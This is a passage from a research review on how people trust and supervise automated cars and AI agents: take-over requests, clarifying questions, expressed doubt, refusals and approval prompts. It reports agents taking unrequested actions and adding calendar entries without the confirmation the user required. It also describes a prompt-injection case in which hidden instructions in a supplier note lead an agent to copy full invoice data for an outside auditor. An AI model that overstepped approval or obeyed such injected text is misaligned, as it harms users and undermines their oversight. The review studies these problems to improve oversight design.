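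Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the 129-study analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) against reading too much into its averages, because some drivers take much longer than average and collisions happen among these outliers. They also stress that the analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. The time a developer takes to answer a prompt is an equally poor guide to the quality of the answer, except perhaps when it is too short for the developer to have read anything.

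A car can also prepare its driver before it hands back control. Lu (2019) tested a "monitoring request", which asks the driver to start watching the road because a take-over request may follow. Forty-one people drove a simulator with and without it. Lu concludes that such requests could make automated driving safer and more acceptable, but that their effect on calibrated trust and reliance needs more study. According to the memory for goals theory, this kind of early warning should help. A coding agent could similarly alert the user a minute before it expects to need a decision.

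### What hand-backs and malfunctions do to trust

Researchers at Ulm University ran two simulator experiments to track people's trust during a drive. Participants repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7 on short questionnaires while the simulation was paused.

In the first experiment, 31 people with an average age of 24 rode in a car with conditional automation along 23 miles of motorway. While the car drove, they played Tetris on a tablet. They could win a prize for a high score, but their score fell to zero if they had an accident or broke a traffic rule. The car overtook other vehicles seven times. Everyone got one take-over request during the main drive and another after it. For 16 of the 31, the car also malfunctioned halfway through. It gave visual and audible signals, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The person then drove for a short time. The malfunction was mild,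 because the car detected its own fault and stopped safely.

The second experiment, with 47 people, had no take-over requests. The researchers varied whether the car malfunctioned and what people knew beforehand. Informed participants learned that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced one such stop during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

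| Event | People | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request | All 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second take-over request, no earlier malfunction | 15 | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second take-over request, earlier malfunction | 16 | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, uninformed | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
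| Malfunction, second experiment, informed | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust rose over the drive when nothing went wrong, from 4.88 to 5.72 in the first experiment. The first take-over request interrupted that rise only briefly. The malfunction caused a larger drop, but trust had recovered by the next rating. At the end of the main drive, people who had seen the malfunction trusted the car as much as those who hadn't.

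After the second take-over request, however, trust kept falling in both groups. This could mean that people forgive one hand-back but not repeated ones, which would be a problem for an agent that stops many times a day. But the evidence is thin. Participants rated their trust only once more after that request, so the study would have missed a slower recovery. That last questionnaire was also longer than the two before it and asked about the car's reliability and competence as well as trust. The Ulm researchers suspect that the extra questions made people more critical at another point in the drive, where trust dipped slightly even among people whose car had worked perfectly.

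Explaining malfunctions beforehand seems to have prevented most of the drop. Trust fell by 0.47 among uninformed participants and by 0.08 among informed ones. The explanation did not lower trust at the start. But the groups had only eleven and twelve people, and the researchers tested whether trust fell within each group, which is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between the groups. Informed participants had also practised with a malfunction, so the benefit may have come from that practice rather than the explanation.

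It is also unclear whether a smaller drop in trust is desirable. People who know why a car stops may reasonably keep trusting it when the cause is absent, or they may just be less alarmed by a fault that should worry them. The Ulm experiments recorded only ratings, and telling these possibilities apart would require measuring behaviour, such as whether informed people watched the car more closely near white trucks.

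Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, found the same temporary drop among 80 German and Chinese drivers. Trust was higher after the drive than before it in both groups, despite the requests. But drivers' self-reported trust was unrelated to the behavioural measures, so a recovery in ratings may be weak evidence of how closely people watch the car.

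In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people ride in a simulated car for three drives of about 15 minutes each, with videos to watch. They rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

Average trust fell by 31% after the first swerve when it came early and by 35% when it came late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who had the early swerves, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve and eventually recovered fully. They watched the road more after the failure, then returned to their original level. Lee and See's theory suggested that early unreliability would do lasting damage to trust, but this experiment found none, at least within a single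 drive.

Ebinger and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that people adjust their trust to the car's performance, but drivers may have regained trust too soon. The car had swerved twice for no reason they knew of, and nobody had told them it was repaired. About ten minutes of normal driving is weak evidence that it wouldn't swerve again. Similarly, if a coding agent deleted the wrong folder twice in one morning, few people would advise its user to trust it fully again within a few hours.

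The earlier drives showed that people also respond to risk. In a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing half their pay, people's average trust was 3.77 out of 7, compared with 5.72 on a sunny drive. They took over 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and looked at the video 27% of the time instead of 42%. The swerves were also faults in the car's driving, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would change their behaviour if only the stakes rose.

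Across these experiments, an announced hand-back lowered trust far less than an error did. The first take-over request in Ulm lowered it by about 4%, the announced malfunction by 11%, and Ebinger's unannounced swerves by about a third. The experiments used different cars and questions, so only the order of these figures deserves much weight. That order suggests that designers need not worry much about losing trust when an agent stops, if the alternative is a visible mistake.

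### Do announced limits make people careless?

Drivers who have learned that a car alerts them when it reaches its limits might stop watching the road when there is no alert. Users might likewise stop monitoring an AI agent that pauses when it needs help. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with drivers. In the study, 45 people drove the same simulated city route five times, for 25 minutes each time, with a day or two between drives. The car was partially automated, so drivers were responsible for watching the road. It tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away too long.

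For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything. For the other 23, it reached five limits in every drive (for example, at certain left turns or in heavy rain), and each time it issued a take-over request four seconds before switching off. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed without warning for everyone. It ignored a 10 km/h sign and kept heading for a construction barrier, which it would hit less than six seconds after passing the sign.

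| Response to the unannounced failure | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered announced limits reacted sooner. They also trusted the car less, averaging 3.21 on a five-point scale compared with 3.54 for the other group. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, but drivers with announced limits spent more of that time looking at the instruments, which showed whether the automation was on.

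Drivers trusted the car less and were better at detecting unannounced errors, as we would expect if they took a pause as a sign of incapacity. We would expect the opposite if they believed that the car always knew its limits. At first glance, this is encouraging for agents that pause, because the requests to take over seem to have kept drivers alert to unannounced errors.

The study's design weakens that conclusion. Nkusi and colleagues studied the two groups separately, one in spring and one in autumn, and didn't randomly assign people to them. The drivers who would meet announced limits already trusted the car less before their first drive, so the limits can't fully explain the difference in trust. By the final failure, these drivers had also taken over more than twenty times, and that practice may be why they reacted sooner. A developer who has pressed "yes" more than twenty times has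 had less useful practice, because approving a request doesn't involve taking control.

The announced limits also did not make drivers safe. Fifteen of the 23 drivers still passed the sign before they acted, although they were supposed to be watching the road and the car was checking their eyes. A user whose agent works in a background window has no duty to watch it and gets no reminders to do so.

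### A driver with seconds and an agent that waits

A car keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening, so a late response can be fatal, whereas a coding agent can wait for an answer. Figures such as seven seconds are therefore irrelevant to most agents. The finding that people take over better when they have more time is more useful, because a waiting agent can in principle give its user as much time as they want. But the user may still answer in a second just to get rid of the prompt.

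A driver also can't respond to a take-over request just by agreeing to it. The driver has to look at the road, steer and brake, and a careless attempt soon becomes obvious. But a user can approve a permission prompt without understanding it, usually with no visible consequence. The driving experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about approval fatigue. They also involve few requests, from one or two in the Ulm drive to five in each of Nkusi's drives, whereas a developer may get dozens of prompts in a day.

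Trust may also recover differently with AI agents. In the simulators, trust came back while people watched the car drive properly, but a developer who turns to email after answering an agent's question doesn't see the agent work. Trust might then recover more slowly, or it might recover without good reason, because an hour without interruptions looks the same whether the agent has worked well or made a mistake that nobody has found yet.

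Some of the evidence should apply better to AI agents. Drivers and developers both return to a task they have lost track of, and both may have expected the machine to manage alone. That expectation is the most likely cause of the drop in trust after a car hands back control, and it doesn't depend on speed. So a developer's trust should probably dip a little when an agent first stops and recover if its later work is visibly good. Telling users beforehand when and why an agent will stop takes little effort, so it is worth trying even though the evidence comes from only 23 people in a simulator.

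## Experiments with AI assistants that ask questions or admit doubt

A car that hands back control leaves the driver to finish the job, whereas an AI assistant more often asks for information and then finishes the job itself. The user therefore has to judge the result as well as the pause. According to grounding theory, people who have answered a question may feel understood and move on without checking. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether this happens.

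### Two questions before an answer

Each of the 180 participants used a chat assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, having a smart lock installed, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a dinner for friends. The assistant answered 90 participants straight away and asked the other 90 two clarifying questions first.

Each decision had three parts, each with a strict requirement and a preference that was still open. In the smart lock scenario, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. The assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts and followed the replies in its answer. For parts it hadn't asked about, the researchers picked a preference at random.

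Each person got three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might get a plan that followed this preference but missed the deadline because the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. People could find such a violation just by comparing the answer with the requirements, but only 6 of 21 people in a pilot study did so.

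For people who answered questions, one violation was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. If answering questions made people less careful in general, they should have missed both equally often. If it made them feel that a particular matter was settled, they should have missed the first violation more often.

After reading each answer, people either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or chose to use the answer as it was.

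| Answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with a violation | 39% | 52% |
| Violation in a part asked about | – | 60% |
| Violation in the part not asked about | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions accepted more wrong answers, and nearly all of the increase came from answers where the violation was in a part they had discussed. When the violation was elsewhere, they accepted 43% of wrong answers, compared with 39% in the group without questions. They also described the violation less often in their requests for changes when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%).

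They also spent less time on the answers, reading for an average of 55 seconds instead of 81 and then taking 60 seconds instead of 81 to record their decisions. They read faster even when the answer was correct, so the difference wasn't just due to other people puzzling over mistakes.

The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 with them. With questions, they were more likely to accept either kind of answer, and whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 90 times in 100 and the acceptance rates stay the same, the questions would lead people to accept about 13 more correct answers and one more wrong one. If it is right only 50 times in 100, they would accept seven or eight more correct answers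 and six or seven more wrong ones. Accepting one more wrong answer for every 13 more correct ones is a good trade when the assistant is making dinner reservations, but it might not be when the assistant is deleting folders.

Some of the extra acceptance was also deserved. People who had answered questions were less likely to ask for a change to suit a personal preference (11% of answers, compared with 19%), as we would expect if the assistant had already taken their preferences into account.

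The problem was barely visible in participants' ratings. On seven-point scales, people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9), were more satisfied with it (5.3 against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore conclude that the questions were a success, and measuring trust as well would not reveal the problem.

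At the end, the researchers explained each violation and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These reports may be unreliable, since it is easy to believe in hindsight that something seemed wrong. But if they are roughly right, suspicion alone rarely stopped people from accepting the paragraph.

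The scenarios were imaginary, so participants faced no real consequences if a lock arrived late. People might check more carefully when spending their own money. However, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI in daily life.

### Do questions raise trust?

*Ask Before or After?* (Jung and colleagues, 2026), cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence in a conversational system but may also require more mental effort.

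When asked directly, 81% of participants who had answered the assistant's questions said the questions made them trust the final response more, and only 17% said answering took extra effort. Yet their trust ratings were not significantly higher than those of participants who had answered none. This may be because the direct question was about the response, while the trust scale was about the assistant as a whole. People may also be poor judges of what influenced them, in which case the comparison between groups is better evidence. The low reported effort is less surprising, because participants only had to choose between two options whose advantages and drawbacks were spelled out.

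A question is also more useful when the user could not have supplied the information unprompted. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with a total of 163 people who asked AI about their own health. Participants valued an assistant that asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Someone with a headache may not know which symptoms matter, so a question about them is itself useful. A developer gets no such benefit when a coding agent asks for something already written in the project's instructions.

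Bad questions might have different effects from those in Zheng's experiment. The researchers generated three candidates for each part and kept the one they rated highest, and participants gave the questions almost 8 out of 10 for usefulness. So people became less careful after questions they considered good, and improving an assistant's questions may not prevent this.

### Why people check less after they answer

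The results only partly fit the prediction from grounding theory. People felt understood and checked the assistant's work less, but they did not report more trust in the assistant, and the extra mistakes they accepted were mostly in the parts they had discussed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task seem finished. After deciding who will install the lock, a person may see no reason to return to installation, even though the installation deadline was never discussed.

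How well the answer fit people's preferences may also have mattered more than the conversation. Paragraphs on the parts people had discussed matched their stated preferences, while the paragraph on the remaining part followed a random choice. People may skim a paragraph that recommends what they want and read more closely when it recommends something else, which makes them more likely to notice the violation. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by comparing an assistant that asks for people's preferences with one that already has them from an earlier session. If people check equally little with both, the good fit is responsible rather than the act of asking.

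People had also already thought about the topics they discussed, which could explain why they read faster but doesn't by itself explain why they felt less need to double-check.

The cause matters for agent design. If a good fit makes people careless, an agent that learns its user's preferences and stops asking will make them careless too. If the conversation makes them careless, an agent could counteract this by stating what the conversation did not settle. A coding agent might report, for example, that it kept the test data as requested but did not check whether other programs use the deleted files. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, cues of this kind and having the system double-check the parts it asked about, since users are least likely to find mistakes there.

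### A robot that asks its teacher

The assistant in Zheng's experiment asked exactly two questions per task. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) varied how often a robot asked questions and who decided when it asked. They had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a robot with a head, arms and hands. People placed one coloured paper shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of the concept. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. There were 552 possible pairs.

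Each person taught Simon one concept in each of four sessions. In one session, Simon never asked anything. In another, it responded to every example by requesting a specific new one, such as a pair with a large pink circle at the bottom. In a third, it made a request only when it had learned nothing from the teacher's last example or when few informative examples were left. In the fourth, it waited for the teacher to ask whether it had any questions.

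Simon learned better in all three sessions with questions. When it asked none, only six of the 24 people managed to teach the concept exactly, because it was hard to keep track of which combinations they had already shown. People also enjoyed the sessions with questions more and rated Simon as more intelligent in them. The questions did not make Simon seem incapable, perhaps because people expect a learner to ask, whereas they may expect an assistant to know.

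Frequent questions had drawbacks. Some people felt bombarded or thought they had become less important to the process, and one found constant questions easy "because I didn't have to think". Given a choice between the two less frequent kinds of questioning, two-thirds preferred to invite Simon's questions themselves, and some people were confused when Simon asked at moments they couldn't predict. The remaining third liked not having to remember to invite questions. As in McFarlane's experiment on interruptions, people liked to control the timing, but this may suit a teacher giving a robot full attention better than a developer who has left an agent to work alone.

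People acted on a larger share of Simon's requests when it made one after every example than when it asked less often. In the less frequent modes, many requests were for pairs Simon could already classify, and people often noticed and declined. Cakmak and colleagues suspect that these pointless requests also made people less willing to respond to useful ones. They also suggest that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to give up control. If so, an agent that works silently for an hour and then begins to ask may get less cooperation than one that asks from the beginning.

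Simon's questions also affected how people judged what it had learned. After the session without questions, they overestimated how many future examples it would get right. After the sessions with questions, they underestimated it and often kept teaching when it had nothing left to learn. This looks like the opposite of Zheng's result, because questions seem to have made people more cautious about the machine's ability. Part of the difference may be that Simon learned more in those sessions, and people can't overestimate a robot that is always right. The session without questions also always came first, so practice may have affected the comparison. Another plausible reason is that Simon's questions exposed gaps in its own knowledge, whereas the assistant in Zheng's study asked only about things the user hadn't said.

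### When an assistant says it isn't sure

An assistant can admit doubt without asking a question, by adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such phrases in September 2023, when search engines that used language models to answer questions were still new. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them look up anything they liked. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers had chosen the questions so that half of these answers were wrong.

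One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose those answers at random, so doubt was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. A fourth group had no AI.

| Share of people's final answers that were correct | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
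|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people answered more accurately if it expressed doubt, but still less accurately than people without AI. Overall, first-person doubt raised their accuracy from 64% to 73% and reduced how often they agreed with the AI from 81% to 75%. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects that could be due to chance. People were also more likely to report searching the internet themselves when an answer contained first-person doubt (34% compared with 23%).

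Expressions of doubt helped even when they were unrelated to whether an answer was right, apparently because they reminded people to check. There is also no sign that they made people less careful with answers that sounded certain. When the AI's wrong answers expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group corrected 44% of them, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and the figures come from separate statistical models, so the difference may not be real. But if people in the first-person group had decided that the AI knew its limits, they should have corrected fewer of these answers than people who never saw doubt.

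People were less willing to use the system again when it expressed doubt in the first person (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), though their view of its ability and honesty hardly changed. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid the wording that best protected people from mistakes, since it was also the most likely to send them to a competitor.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many phrases that express confidence or doubt. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Doubt had a much smaller effect in Kim's experiment, partly because Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the AI's answers. Someone who ignores the AI, searches the web and reaches the same conclusion still counts as agreeing. Even people who never saw the AI's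 answers gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time.

Doubt would be more useful if it appeared mainly on wrong answers, which depends on whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this ability, which they call predictability, separately from accuracy. After testing 15 models, they concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy and that predictability was one of the two areas most in need of research. This agrees with the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents. If an agent is confident about most of its mistakes, its expressions of doubt will appear in the wrong places, and users may in time learn to ignore them.

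### Declining to answer

A system can also stop without offering an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that users dislike this. In their study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people rated an AI's replies to 18 general questions. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of the answers it did give were false.

People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2. When the AI declined twice and gave a reason, such as having found conflicting information, the rating rose to 1.9. When it declined four times, giving a reason made no reliable difference. Explaining a pause may therefore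 help only when a system pauses rarely.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant's answers seem more credible when it admits it can't answer some questions. People considered the remaining answers equally accurate whether the AI declined often, rarely or never. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that pauses will earn trust, but also reassuring, because half of those answers were false. The participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer, so someone who has acted on bad medical advice might value a refusal more than they did.

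In many workplaces, a system that declines a case passes it to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied what that person should be told. An AI and human volunteers judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which might be camouflaged or far away. The AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. They made different mistakes, so a system that always chose correctly between the two would reach 99.4%. Bondi and colleagues designed their system to refer to a person the 1% of images on which the AI was least likely to be more accurate than one.

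That design assumes people judge a referred image as they would any other. To test this, the researchers showed each participant 80 referred images. For each set of 20, they told the participant only that the AI had deferred, only what it had guessed, both, or neither. People were most accurate when told that the AI had deferred but not what it had guessed.

A likely explanation is that people who learned of the deferral took the image to be difficult and looked harder, while the guess gave them an answer to settle on. The guess was also worthless here, because the researchers had balanced the images so that the AI was wrong on about half. A guess that was usually right might help, but a system that defers only when it is unsure will tend to guess poorly in those cases.

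This advice is easier for AI agents to follow in some pauses than in others. An agent that is unsure which of two folders holds the current data can ask without saying which it favours. But when an agent asks permission to act, the action it proposes reveals its guess.

### Questions that reassure and doubts that warn

These experiments suggest that how carefully people check an AI's answers depends on the kind of pause. People spent less time on an answer and accepted more of its mistakes after the AI asked clarifying questions. When the AI admitted doubt, they searched more and accepted fewer mistakes. People also judged more accurately when they learned that an AI had deferred but did not see its guess.

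The wording of a pause may matter less than what it reveals about the machine. "Would you rather install the lock yourself?" implies that the assistant can do the job once it knows the user's preference, which the user can supply by replying. "I'm not sure the bracket will arrive in time" identifies a weakness in the answer that remains until someone checks. Simon's requests were phrased as questions but, like admitted doubt, they showed people where its knowledge was incomplete.

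This comparison is limited because the experiments used different tasks, and one measured accuracy while the other measured acceptance. Kim's participants answered factual questions and could search the web to check an answer the assistant doubted. Zheng's participants chose among products and plans, so they could reasonably accept an answer because it suited their preferences. A fairer test would give people the same plan with the same hidden mistake after a clarifying question, an admission of doubt, both or neither. Combining the two would be especially informative, since an assistant could ask about a preference and then name the requirement it could not confirm.

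Such a test should also run long enough for people to learn whether the assistant's doubt predicts errors. Kim's participants saw doubt expressed in four answers and got no feedback after each question. Someone who sees doubt in forty answers a day, most of them correct, has good reason to stop checking, just as people have little reason to respond to an alarm that is usually false.

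## Experiments with AI agents that stop for approval

A coding agent that asks before every action can easily send its user forty prompts a day, nearly all about harmless commands. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on what people do when one of those prompts is about a dangerous command.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were interested in. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

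Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode did equally well at any point.

Approval fatigue is probably not the main problem here, although it would explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, or perhaps few people read a line of code carefully in a routine prompt. Either way, a designer who only cut the number of prompts could hope for something like the early rate, which is still poor.

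The size of the drop is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not report how it chose when to show the command. If the late commands went mostly to people who clicked fast enough to reach fifty prompts, fatigue explains less of the drop than it seems to.

A refusal rate this low undermines the case for asking at all. In the folder example, with its invented utilities, asking was never the best option if the developer caught fewer than about 41% of bad deletions. When a deletion is irreversible, asking can be worthwhile with a less attentive developer, but they must still catch about 23%. With a developer who catches 13.6%, the agent would do better not to ask, and to delete the folder only if it was at least 86% sure that deleting was right.

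Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. However, the testers were reviewing every prompt. People might have read more carefully if auto mode had handled the harmless prompts and passed on only the doubtful ones, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

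The result calls for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a temporary environment, and a developer protecting a real project might well read more closely. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and a real danger may be much less obvious than the planted one. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work, but these problems would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

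The experiment is much weaker evidence about an agent that works for an hour without interrupting and then stops once, with an explanation. In the experiment, the dangerous command arrived in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless ones, with nothing to mark it as different. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if people look more carefully when they know a decision is important.

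### Fewer prompts, and prompts that explain more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, with some people getting fewer prompts than others. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had an AI model review the actions for them. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

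The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

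This counts against the idea that people will read each prompt more carefully if they get fewer of them. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, much as answering a clarifying question seems to make people feel that a matter is settled, but this is a guess because the groups differed in several ways at once. A day of 18 actions is also too short to produce the fatigue that fewer prompts are supposed to relieve.

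The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell that the action breaks their rule.

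Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
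| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

In the invoice example, a user shown the last version reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user also sees their original restriction again, but has to notice the conflict themselves.

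From the first version to the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only six. People had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Appropriate reliance requires this kind of improvement, which few of the changes to a pause in earlier experiments achieved. Most of the gain came from the additional information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and it disappeared when a violation depended on several earlier steps.

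The better prompts also took more work. People needed about 17 seconds longer with the last version than with the first, and rated their workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the first. At a hundred prompts a day, the extra reading would take nearly half an hour, which people seem unlikely to keep up. At three prompts a day it would take less than a minute, so detailed explanations suit agents that seldom stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action, which would take little time to read.

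However, the volunteers had unusually good reason to be careful, because half of the requests were unsafe. Even with the shortest prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, many of which looked harmless, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits Meyer's analysis of warnings. An agent in ordinary use would mostly stop for actions that turn out to be fine, and neither experiment shows whether people keep reading a good explanation under those conditions.

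The explanations in this experiment were also always accurate. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues' detection software found 89.2% of 120 violations. A user who had come to depend on its explanations would get no warning of the violations it missed.

### Agents that ignore instructions about asking

In the experiments described so far, people had to decide whether to approve an action. Oh and colleagues studied how people judge the agent for asking at all, as part of their work on Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment for testing agents that take the initiative. Nearly all of their 30 participants (24 students and six working professionals) had used AI agents before.

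Each participant read four logs of a simulated week from the user's point of view. In one log, a language student tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and then reports it. The slot is free and nothing goes wrong. In other logs, the user has told the agent to go ahead by itself, but it keeps asking for approval. The work is correct in every log, so only the agent's decisions about asking can affect the ratings.

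Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped following the instructions, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to following them. In the log where the agent got it right, then wrong, then right again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the last action at 4.71 out of 5.

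Trust declined over the week both when the agent repeatedly acted without required approval and when it repeatedly asked for approval it didn't need. One participant "stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". Unnecessary questions could cause distrust, and not just annoyance, because an agent that asks after being told not to gives its user some reason to wonder which other instructions it will ignore.

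People were nevertheless more forgiving of unnecessary questions than of unapproved actions. In another part of the study, they chose between an agent that followed the user's instructions about whether to ask but left out a detail of the work, and one that completed the work but ignored those instructions. When the user wanted to be asked, 68.3% chose the agent that asked. When the user wanted the agent to go ahead, only 15.0% chose the agent that did so, and the rest accepted a needless question to get the complete work. An agent that is unsure whether its user wants to be asked would therefore lose less by asking.

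The same question can raise or lower trust in an agent, depending on what the user asked for. This complicates the predictions that a pause lowers trust because the agent seems incapable, or raises it because the agent seems to know its limits. Participants also seem to have judged the agent by the user's instructions rather than their own tastes. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that followed instructions in 85.7% of comparisons where they shared the user's preference, and in 90.6% of those where they didn't.

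The exact size of the drops deserves less weight. The survey page reminded participants of their earlier rating and repeated the user's instructions, which made it easy to notice whenever the agent departed from them. A real user might forget the instruction, or never notice that the agent had added a session by itself. Participants also read a week's events in a few minutes and had no work of their own for the agent to interrupt. Their ratings show how people judge an agent that asks at the wrong times, but the study did not test whether they would then check its work more closely.

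### Editing plans and approving steps

An agent can also stop for approval by showing people a plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's planning and execution helps people trust it when they should and not when they shouldn't.

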